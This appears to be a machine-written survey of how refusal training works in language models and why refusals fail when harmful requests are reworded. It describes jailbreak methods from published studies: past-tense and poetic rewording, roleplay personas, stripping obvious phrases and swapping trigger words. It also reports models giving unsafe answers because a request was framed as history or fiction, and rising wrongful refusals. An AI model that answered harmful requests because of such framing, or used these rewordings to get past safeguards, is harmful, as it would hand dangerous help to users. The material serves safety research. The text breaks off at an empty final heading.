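# Gaps in refusal training across online genres, dialects, slang and jargon

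## How refusals are trained and how wording is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in a first phase, called pretraining, from very large collections of web pages, books and computer code. Some of that material describes how to commit fraud, build weapons or harass people, and a model that has only been pretrained will often reproduce it on request. Developers therefore add refusal training, a later phase in which the model learns to decline harmful requests, mostly from example conversations.

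A harmful request can be an ordinary sentence, a poem, or a line in a game where the model plays a character, and it can use a regional dialect or the slang of an online community. A model that has learned to refuse one of these forms may not refuse the others. Researchers mainly test this by sending a model the same request in two wordings and comparing the replies.

### From examples to refusals

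Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs, each a request with the reply that a good assistant would give, and adjusts the model's parameters until it assigns those replies a high probability. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a comparison of training methods, calls this "pure imitation learning". Harmful requests come with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity to minimize as a weighted sum:

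α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired reply, so it shrinks as that reply becomes more likely. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Raising it favours safety but may make the model less useful.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which making refusals about 5% of training pairs was often enough to get safe replies to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. This result applies to prompts similar to those tested and guarantees little about others. The choice of harmless pairs also matters. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers safety training in many languages, includes short harmless requests because almost all the short tasks in the safety data would otherwise end in a refusal.

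Many developers follow this with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply in each pair marked as better. In the older method, people rank replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The idea predates OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *RISA* (2026) describes as combining it with supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a second model. For safety training, the pairs can come from the model's own output. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the model answers each harmful request three times, and if the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe reply, the refusal becomes the preferred reply in the pair.

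In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies instead of learning from a fixed target reply. A grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for instance, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt and measured the refusal rate separately from safety. The separate measure is needed because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

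OpenAI has since changed what the grader rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method used for GPT-5, in which each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful. A curt refusal is safe but earns little, and a refusal that points to a harmless alternative earns more. The earlier method rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, and Yuan and colleagues consider it brittle. They gave o3, a model trained that way, two requests for the same hazardous technical details, and it answered one in full and refused the other. The two differed in how openly the wording suggested a bad purpose. A single pair of requests cannot give a rate, but it is a clear case of a refusal that depended on phrasing.

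The developers of OLMo 3, an open model family, released its intermediate versions, so the effect of each training stage can be measured. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the versions with 7 billion parameters on *SORRY-Bench*, a set of harmful requests compiled by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024). The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0%, preference training raised it again, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9%. On a second test set, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 9.8%. In this family, imitating example pairs produced nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers, so the content of those pairs matters a great deal. Larger commercial models may differ.

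### Three places where a request can stop

The refusal a user sees may come from a separate filter rather than the language model. Many products run an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens the request and can block it. If the request gets through, the language model may refuse it, and this is the only step that refusal training affects. An output filter may then screen the complete or partial answer and withhold it. Input classifiers and output filters of this kind are also called guard models.

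Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted refusals by models separately from blocks by the filters around them. Over 7,664 prompts from public test sets, the input classifier in front of Anthropic's Opus 5 blocked 794, and Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refusals came from the classifier. The test sets list 517 of the 794 blocked prompts as harmless. On the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks, and Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 had no input blocks and one output-filter event. A test of wording on Opus 5 through its public interface would therefore mix two systems with different training, while the same test on Haiku 4.5 would come close to measuring the model alone.

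The steps are now less clearly separated. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic put one classifier before the model and one after it, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), replaces the input classifier with one that also reads the answer alongside the request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can intervene while it is still writing. Safeguards can also act without a refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

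Developers often test the model without its surrounding safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety evaluations done this way and notes that its tests against deliberate attacks cover one layer of protection. These results are the right ones for judging refusal training, but they overstate what an ordinary user could get from the finished product.

### What counts as a register

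A register is a way of writing tied to a situation or a group. Linguists often use the word only for situations and treat dialects separately, but this section uses it for both because the same test for refusals applies to each. Four kinds of register matter here.

Slang and specialist jargon change the vocabulary and can leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own words, grammar and spelling. In Scots, for example, "How long should I boil an egg?" becomes "How lang should I bile an egg?" Genres such as verse and fan fiction (stories by fans about existing characters) change what sort of text the user appears to want. Roleplay is a form of interaction that gives the model a part to play. It may run over many turns, so sometimes no single sentence contains the request.

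These differences affect what a test can measure. A request needs the same answer whether it uses a jargon term or the plain equivalent. A request for a story is somewhat different, because a vague scene can satisfy it without giving usable instructions, and someone has to decide whether that scene counts as harmful help.

*SORRY-Bench*, by Xie and colleagues, contains 440 harmful requests written as plain instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and 8,800 more made by rewording each request in 20 ways. The rewordings include slang, uncommon dialects and technical terms, but also translations, persuasion techniques and ciphers, which are not registers. Compliance rates varied considerably from one rewording to another across more than 50 models, so an average over all 20 would reveal little about dialect or slang.

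### The paired test

To test a register, a researcher takes a set of harmful requests in ordinary standard prose (the plain requests) and rewrites each one in the register. The researcher sends both versions to the same model under the same settings. A judge model, another language model given written criteria, then labels each reply as harmful or harmless.

Graders have to judge a reply by more than its opening words. Xie and colleagues count a reply as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the harmful request, even when it starts with an apology or a warning. They count everything else as refusal, including a friendly reply that contains nothing usable. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes less computing but is much less accurate. GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of Jordan's prompts according to a phrase search, but 20.9% according to two judge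 models, because it often opens with a refusal and then answers. Judge models also make mistakes, and may make more of them in some registers than in others.

The share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply is the unsafe-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. It depends on the judge, the requests and the model's settings, as Latif and colleagues point out, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. A difference between two wordings within one study is on firmer ground:

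register gap = unsafe-response rate in the register − unsafe-response rate in plain wording

Suppose a model gives 5 unsafe answers to 100 requests in plain wording, and 20 when the same requests are written in the register. The rates are 5% and 20%, so the register gap is 15 percentage points. A negative gap would mean the register made the model safer.

Because each request appears in both wordings, the researcher also knows which responses changed. The 15 points could come from 15 responses that turned unsafe and none that turned safe, or from 20 that turned unsafe and 5 that turned safe. McNemar's test, the usual statistical check for such data, uses only the responses that changed and gives the probability that chance would produce a split at least that uneven. The probability is about 0.00006 in the first case and 0.004 in the second. Both results would be convincing, but the model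 in the second case is much less predictable.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reworded 370 harmful requests in four ways before testing: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect framing. Only some of these resemble registers, but the same design could be used to test them. The researchers sent the same texts to five models. The judge came from a company whose models were not being tested, agreed closely with a human annotator, and checked whether each rewording kept the original intent. To measure the effect of chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the plain requests to two of the models five times. The wording of the replies varied, but no request that had first received a safe reply later received an unsafe one.

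Six of the 20 comparisons (four rewordings on five models) showed a statistically clear difference in unsafe responses, and all but one were decreases. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 responses went from safe to unsafe and 2 went from unsafe to safe, a net increase of 5.9 percentage points. With indirect framing, DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe responses fell from 18.9% to 6.8%. Yet 5% to 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in plain wording and an unsafe one in at least one of the four rewordings, so an overall difference near zero can hide many individual changes. Between 6% and 18% of harmless prompts were refused only after rewording, so part of the effect may be general sensitivity to phrasing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and so few responses changed in each comparison that the tests could have missed moderate differences.

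### A hypothesis about why wording matters

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation, proposing two ways safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A developer trains one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts make the first two aims conflict with the third. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a kind of input that it has never seen refused. It then answers as competently as it would any other request.

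Wei and colleagues ran an early form of the paired test. They took 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety testing, sent them to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both plainly and in modified forms, and labelled the replies by hand. In plain wording, GPT-4 gave one unsafe answer and Claude gave none. A condition built on poems produced about four unsafe answers from each model, which suggests a gap but is too few to establish one. Four popular roleplay prompts produced unsafe answers from GPT-4 between 0% and 75% of the time. With Claude, three of them produced none and the fourth produced them 9% of the time. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful roleplay, and Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same roleplays.

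That result fits the idea that models keep refusing when their training has covered the form of the request. It does not show that mismatched generalization is the cause, because Wei and colleagues attribute the success of those roleplay prompts on GPT-4 largely to competing objectives. A difference in refusals between registers does not by itself show which of the two causes is responsible. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of commercial models, so they had only "indirect confirmation" of either cause. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two-cause explanation a "prominent hypothesis".

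Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, since each new ability adds another kind of input that safety training has to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read requests in a common computer text encoding, and most of its replies were too confused to label. GPT-4 could read them and answered some. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. This also applies to guard models, which cannot flag threats in a dialect they are unable to read.

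Paired tests can check whether mismatched generalization explains differences between registers. If it does, a model that understands a register well but whose safety data contain little of it should give unsafe responses more often in that register than in plain wording. The gap should be small where the model cannot follow the register, and should shrink when developers add refusals written in it. If a register is well understood but rare in the safety data, finding no gap or a negative one would count against this explanation. The decreases that Zhou and colleagues found already rule out the simpler claim that any departure from plain wording makes a model less safe. Mismatched generalization is harder to test because its predictions depend on what the safety data contain.

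## What safety training data contains and what users write

Safety data include the training sets that models learn to refuse from and the test sets that researchers use to check those models. In the best-known public sets, many harmful requests are short, direct and in standard English. By contrast, in one large public collection of real chatbot conversations, about a third of those in English ask for fiction.

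### How researchers make public safety data

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. People, usually the researchers publishing the dataset, wrote 70 of them by hand. Another 26 came from templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps that a program fills. Language models generated 21 of the 102 sets released since 2023. Very few sets contain conversations that people had with a chatbot for their own purposes. Of the 59 sets released in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. Most of the 144 are for testing, and only six consist of good replies written for training.

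Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, from 2022, is widely used for training. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, counted more than 200 models trained on it. For the harmless part, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to draw harmful replies out of a model but did not define harm. Some asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The workers then compared two replies and marked the more harmful one. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the vocabulary leaned towards slurs and words about crime. They grouped the prompts mainly by topic, such as theft, drugs and privacy, so their audit can't be used to tell how many prompts are stories or use slang.

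In a sample of about 4,200 replies that workers had preferred as less harmful, only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In another 44.5%, the model failed to answer properly, and the remaining 43.7% were still harmful. Training on these preferences therefore gives a model few examples of good refusals in any register.

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew on a related Anthropic collection, in which people had tried to provoke a model over several turns. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context where the question seemed too short. The resulting prompts average 13.61 words. More than 70 crowdworkers, all with a college-level education and proficient English, judged the answers against 14 categories of harm. The larger version has 333,963 annotated question-answer pairs from only 16,851 different prompts.

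WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 pairs described in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), draws more on real use. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and GPT-3.5 wrote refusals to them. From two logs of real chatbot conversations, the developers picked about 16,850 prompts that had got past a lightly trained model. GPT-4 listed the tactics in these prompts, including uses of style, format and genre. Language models used the list to rewrite the direct requests as 82,728 indirect ones. The remaining pairs are harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

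The prompts from the logs contained 6.26 such devices on average, against about two in samples from three older public training sets. The developers had selected the log prompts for being evasive, so the comparison overstates how much ordinary harmful requests differ from the training sets. WildJailbreak probably covers more registers than the older sets, but language models wrote it, and a model's version of a fan's request may lack the vocabulary, detail and length of a real one.

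### Repeated requests and obvious phrases

AdvBench, a 2023 test set, contains 520 harmful requests, but many are nearly the same. It has 24 questions about bombs, which often differ by only one or two words, according to *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test set on US crime.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured this repetition across the whole set. They used a small language model to convert each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. Over 45% of the AdvBench requests had a near-identical partner, scoring at least 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, a newer test set, had less repetition. At the same 0.85 threshold, 16% of its requests had a close match, against 3.5% of the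 mathematics problems.

When Golchin and Wetter merged AdvBench requests with similarity scores above 0.9, only 207 of the 520 remained. If a model reliably refuses a frequently repeated request, each repetition raises its overall score, which may then look better than it should.

Golchin and Wetter also listed the 40 most frequent words and short phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many name a crime, such as "commit identity theft", or make a guilty purpose obvious, such as "without getting caught". They argue that people with bad intentions rarely write like this, so these test sets partly measure whether a model reacts to obvious phrases. But they did not compare the phrases with a sample of real harmful requests. The WildJailbreak developers discarded flagged prompts from real users when a lightly trained model already handled them safely, which suggests that some people do ask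 directly.

People who work with these datasets have also noticed the repetition. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse data for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. One said that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. Another said that BeaverTails had more than 100 harmful actions, but most of its sentences reworded the same ones.

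Twelve of the practitioners had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused data usually kept its categories of harm and, the interviewers found, rarely challenged them. One participant considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks. But a dataset can cover every category on such a list, including fraud and weapons, with examples written only in plain prose. Nineteen participants worked on single requests rather than longer conversations, which leaves out roleplay that develops over many turns. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, such as linguists or fan fiction writers.

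Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited took part. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how public datasets are made than of what large developers do.

Some public datasets have a richer vocabulary. *TRIDENT* (2025) reports good scores for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset on two measures of word variety. But a dataset can score well by covering many topics, even if it contains no dialect or slang.

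### How far English dominates

Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued, 113 (78.5%) are only in English. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its test cases are automatic translations from English. The other 143 together cover 31 languages.

Research papers show a similar imbalance. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and their workshops. In 2020, six safety papers dealt only with English and one covered another language. By 2024 the numbers were 118 and 35. Yong and colleagues describe this as a widening gap, which is true in absolute numbers, but the share of papers covering another language was about 23% in 2024, close to the year before and higher than in 2020. Even Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as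 English.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, and a paper that doesn't mention English is unlikely to specify which variety its data contain. Work on other languages has the same problem. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and had to group the regional varieties of each language together, because not all publications identify the variety. These surveys therefore cannot show how much safety data exists in Nigerian English or Brazilian Portuguese.

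Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that many of the studies relied on automatic translations of existing test sets. The translated requests keep the topics and directness of the originals and contain little of the slang or local phrasing that speakers would use themselves.

### What people ask chatbots to write

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analyses real use in WildChat, one of the two logs behind WildJailbreak. It covers the 573,453 English conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, collected the conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Users needed no account but had to agree that their conversations could be published.

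The three researchers first excluded conversations whose vocabulary suggested non-fiction. They then used a language model, o4-mini, to classify whether the user had asked for fiction in the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation. The broad definition of fiction included roleplay and "what if" questions about existing characters. To check the results, the researchers labelled 300 random conversations themselves. When the model identified fiction, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 94% of the fiction in the sample. A simple search for words such as "story" and "scene" gave almost the same total, but only about half of the conversations were the same. The search missed many stories and picked up requests for computer scripts.

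The model classified 195,271 conversations, or 34%, as fiction. Of these, 49% were fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit, with some overlap. Both shares are probably too low, because in the hand-labelled sample the model found 85% of the fan fiction and only 69% of the explicit material.

WildChat also labels a conversation "toxic" if either of two automatic filters flagged at least one turn. Of the 94,870 English conversations with this label, 67,744 (about 71%) are fiction, so a developer who used the label to find difficult prompts would mostly find stories. The label does not measure harmful requests, because a love scene or a villain's threats can set off a filter without helping anyone do harm.

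Of the users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and one person started nearly the same story thousands of times. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. The 34% figure describes the text that the models had to handle, while 7.1% is closer to how common asking for fiction is among users.

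Nobody knows exactly who these users were. The researchers estimate that there were about 10,000 and suggest that they were more technically skilled than most. Because the service was free and anonymous, it may also have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable, and people who wanted explicit material. The sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general, and habits may have changed since 2024. The researchers did not sort conversations by dialect or slang, so the study has no similar figures for either.

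Even so, it shows that real requests can differ greatly in form from the public safety data. The median opening prompt in the fiction conversations was 103 words long, more than seven times the average in *BeaverTails*. Many users specified characters, relationships and plot in detail. One asked for a scene from a Japanese video game in which two named characters reveal that they are evil, and listed their personality traits and said they needed new outfits. A refusal learned from questions of about 14 words may or may not carry over to a harmful request within such a long, detailed prompt.

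Safety datasets differ less from real use in how repetitive they are. Gupta and colleagues measured repetition among users with the same small language model that Golchin and Wetter used, and with a similar threshold. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, on average about 42% of a person's opening prompts closely repeated an earlier one. For the most active 2%, the figure was 69%. AdvBench loses about 60% of its requests when near-duplicates are merged. Duplication alone therefore does not make a dataset unrealistic, but in a test set each repeated request takes the place of one that could have tested something new.

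Pretraining data probably includes a great deal of fan fiction. For *Reviews Matter*, Frens, Davis and colleagues (2018) copied the stories on Fanfiction.net, a large public archive, in early 2017. They collected about 6.8 million stories by 1.5 million authors, totaling 61.5 billion words. That is more than 250,000 times the combined length of all the unique prompts in *BeaverTails*, which is roughly 230,000 words.

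The size of the archive does not prove that any developer trained on it. Gupta and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that models know this kind of material. In the video game scene, GPT-4 correctly supplied a meeting place and supporting characters that the user hadn't mentioned, but it could have learned those details from game guides or fan encyclopedias instead. The comparison still suggests how a model could become fluent in a register while seeing very few refusals in it.

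### What the laboratories do not publish

Leading developers rarely release the data they use for safety. *SafetyPrompts* reviews 29 model releases that ranked highly with users in July 2024. Developers reported safety results for 16 of them, and for 11 of those they used undisclosed test data. Training data is even harder to examine. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* notes that developers of frontier models kept it private even when they released the models' parameters. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with technical reports and found that 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and red teaming in more than one language. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it.

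The view that laboratories' safety data under-represent certain registers is an inference from how their models behave. Golchin and Wetter rewrote requests from public test sets to remove the obvious phrases, and unsafe answers rose sharply in all ten models they tested on AdvBench. Because the models came from several companies, they conclude that private safety data probably rely on similar phrases. That would explain the result, but the rewriting changed more than individual phrases, and weaknesses in the training method could have the same effect as gaps in the data.

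Evidence also suggests that private training data are better than public data. On 2,000 indirect harmful requests from WildJailbreak, chat models trained on open data, such as Tulu 2 and Vicuna, did clearly worse than Llama 3 and GPT-4, whose training data are private. Model size or training method may explain some of this gap. But if the private data are part of the reason, laboratories may already cover registers missing from the public sets.

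## Why a refusal can fail when only the wording changes

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to work out what the request means, recognize that answering would be harmful, and decline even though most of its training rewards helpfulness. New wording could disrupt any of these three steps. Mismatched generalization, the idea that a model understands more kinds of wording than it has learned to refuse, doesn't specify which step fails.

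The model may not understand the wording. A request in dense slang could look like nonsense, or like some other, harmless question.

A model may interpret a reworded request correctly but not detect the harm. It can then answer competently, because the text lacks whatever normally triggers a refusal.

A model may also recognise the harm but treat the genre as permission to answer. Its training data includes many novels that describe murders and many histories that describe massacres.

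Failing to recognise harm is the clearest case of mismatched generalization. Treating a genre as permission is closer to what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, because an instruction to tell a story conflicts with refusing. But it could also arise because the safety data contain few refusals of stories, which would make it mismatched generalization too. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* that both causes usually contribute. In their reading, verse takes a request outside the range of the safety data, and a fictional setting can make safety policies seem not to apply. They did not test this interpretation.

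A failure to understand is the easiest of the three to check. A model that misreads a request can't give a competent harmful answer to it. It will write something confused or irrelevant, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with encoded text, and a judge model will usually label that harmless. Refusals would become rarer, but the unsafe-response rate would hardly rise. When Golchin and Wetter reworded public test requests, their judge model also rated whether each unsafe answer would work in practice, and it judged that nearly all of them would. The effect of model size is also evidence against misreading. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti et al., 2025) tested 25 models and found that larger ones generally gave more unsafe answers to verse. Poor reading ability should have produced the opposite pattern. It could still explain failures in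 small models and guard models, or in registers that are rare in the pretraining data.

The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the model gives a competent harmful answer. Researchers have tried to separate them by looking inside the models.

### Signals of harm and refusal inside a model

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a long list of numbers. To find a pattern in these numbers that tracks harm, researchers average them over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

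harm direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The further a new request's numbers lie along this direction, the stronger its harm signal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal activations at the last token of the user's request reflect whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the fixed markers that the software adds to the end of a prompt, the activations reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

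To show that these signals were different, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered no. According to the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, the answer changed to yes when they artificially strengthened the harm signal, but generally stayed no when they strengthened the refusal signal. With some prompts that got past the model's refusals, the refusal signal dropped while the harm signal remained high, as the permission explanation predicts.

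*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of disguised request on Llama-3.1-8B, using only prompts that had produced harmful answers, and found similar patterns on a Qwen model. Prompts that gave the model a persona to play suppressed the refusal signal but kept the harm signal. Requests that another language model had reworded to hide their purpose lost the harm signal. Roleplay therefore seems to work more by making the model treat a harmful request as allowed, while rewording seems to work more by keeping the model from recognising the harm. The refusal signal stayed active for the reworded requests, yet the model answered them, so this signal alone does not decide the reply.

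The researchers also measured the harm signal over the first 32 tokens of each answer. For both kinds of prompt, it was about as strong as in other harmful answers. They conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, but too late to switch to a refusal.

That conclusion depends on what the signal measures. Chua and colleagues derived their directions for requests from 300 ordinary prompts and 300 AdvBench prompts, which are full of obviously harmful phrases. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, another post on LessWrong, warns that such directions can pick up superficial vocabulary instead of meaning. If so, the signal could disappear when a request loses those phrases and return when the answer introduces new ones, regardless of what the model recognised in between.

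### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* how much a refusal could depend on a small change of grammar. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests from ten categories as questions about the past. They sent 20 versions of each request to eight models, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the 20 replies was harmful.

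GPT-4o answered 88% of the requests by this measure, compared with 1% when they were direct. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. Twenty attempts give a model many chances to fail, so these differences are larger than the register gap in an ordinary paired test. With only one rewording per request, GPT-4o's rate was 57%, still 56 percentage points above its rate for direct requests. The 88% figure is based on GPT-4's judgments, and it fell to 65% when Llama-3 70B judged the same replies.

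Questions about the future had less effect. GPT-4o answered 61% of them within 20 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons. The safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would make this a gap in coverage. Or models may treat questions about history as more innocent, which would be a form of permission.

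To test whether training coverage was the problem, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on 50 harmful requests not used in training, again with 20 attempts each, and on harmless requests about similar topics.

| Past-tense refusals in the training mix | Unsafe-response rate in the past tense | Wrongful refusals |
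|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The gap shrank once the training data covered the form, as mismatched generalization predicts. However, wrongful refusals also rose steeply, so some of the improvement came from the model refusing more of everything. The result also fits the permission explanation, because the new examples could have taught the model that phrasing a harmful request as a historical question doesn't make it acceptable.

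Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, provide more direct evidence that models can treat the past tense as permission to answer. Within 20 attempts, o1-preview answered 78% of the past-tense requests and o1-mini answered 84%. In the summaries of their reasoning, the models acknowledged that a request might be harmful but often justified answering because the question was historical. These summaries may not show what produced the answers, and many of the answers were too general to be of much use. OpenAI's input filters had the same weakness. On average, they blocked 78% of the direct requests and 27% of those in the past tense.

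Andriushchenko and Flammarion also concluded that refusals transfer better between languages than between tenses. They tested only tenses themselves and relied on earlier studies for languages, at least one of which was about reducing toxic text. They suggest that a model represents a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way internally, so a refusal learned in English carries over, whereas past and present need different representations. If they are right, unfamiliar words and spelling may matter less than whether the new wording changes what the request seems to be about. Their experiment did not test wording alone, because a question about the past can be answered with history instead of instructions.

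The models in the study are now several generations old, so the figures do not describe current systems. Rates were lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for most other topics, and this finding did anticipate later work. The two researchers suggest that such requests contain more conspicuous words.

### Words that trigger refusals

Some words make a refusal more likely even when they don't change the request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of these trigger words on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They started with harmless prompts that sound dangerous and kept the ones the models refused. They then replaced one word in each prompt with a synonym that had no harmful associations and collected ten replies to every version.

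This single replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, the researchers replaced a word that had almost no effect on the model's internal refusal signal, and the rate changed by at most 2 points, which could be chance. They had chosen which word to replace by deleting words from the prompt and measuring how far each deletion moved the signal.

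Adding a word had the opposite effect. When the researchers added an unrelated word for something harmful to the end of 130 prompts that all eight models had previously answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. They examined one model, Qwen3.5-4B, more closely. When asked in a separate chat, it could usually pick out the word that didn't belong. But when it refused a harmless prompt ending in such a word, it treated the word as part of the request 98.6% of the time.

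Refusals of harmful requests also depend on particular words. Replacing the word that named the harm lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points but raised a guard model's harmfulness score for the replies by at most 0.04. Most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers.

One of their experiments also bears on the permission explanation. The researchers added single words to prompts for Qwen3.5-4B. Words that suggested a fictional, educational or professional purpose didn't measurably lower refusals, but words that named a literary style or tone lowered them by about 19 points on harmful prompts, compared with neutral words. If the model refused less because a request was fictional, the word for fiction should have lowered refusals at least as much. However, a single word is a weak substitute for a whole story, and the model also wrote its replies in the named style, which may have made them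 less usable.

The words that trigger refusals differ from model to model. When researchers measured the effect of 71,583 words on Qwen3.5-4B's refusal signal, sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked near the top. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models, but the other models' rankings agreed only moderately with Qwen3.5-4B's, so replacing a word may change one model's reply without changing another's.

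### How a model learns trigger words

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a harmful request depends only on how probable the model makes the refusal. The loss doesn't indicate which part of the request was harmful, so the model can lower it by relying on any feature that is common in refused requests and rare in answered ones. The word "steal" is one such feature, and so is a harmless phrase that happens to appear in many harmful examples.

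*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests this by using GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request while keeping everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After supervised fine-tuning with a weight of 0.2 on the refusals, it refused 71.4%.

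GPT-4o then rewrote the cleaned requests in three steps, each further from the training text. The refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%. All of these requests were harmless, so the model was reacting to their resemblance to the training examples. If it reacts to harmful requests in the same way, it would refuse them less often when they are written in verse or slang, because they would resemble those examples less. The experiment did not test this. Its main purpose was to reduce wrongful refusals by adding the cleaned requests, with helpful answers, to the training data.

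Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita also did not test whether safety training creates the trigger words they found. They propose measuring the same words at successive stages of training. Until someone does this, pretraining cannot be ruled out as a source of some of the effect, because pretraining data also contains these words in warnings and news reports.

### Refusals as a narrow response pattern

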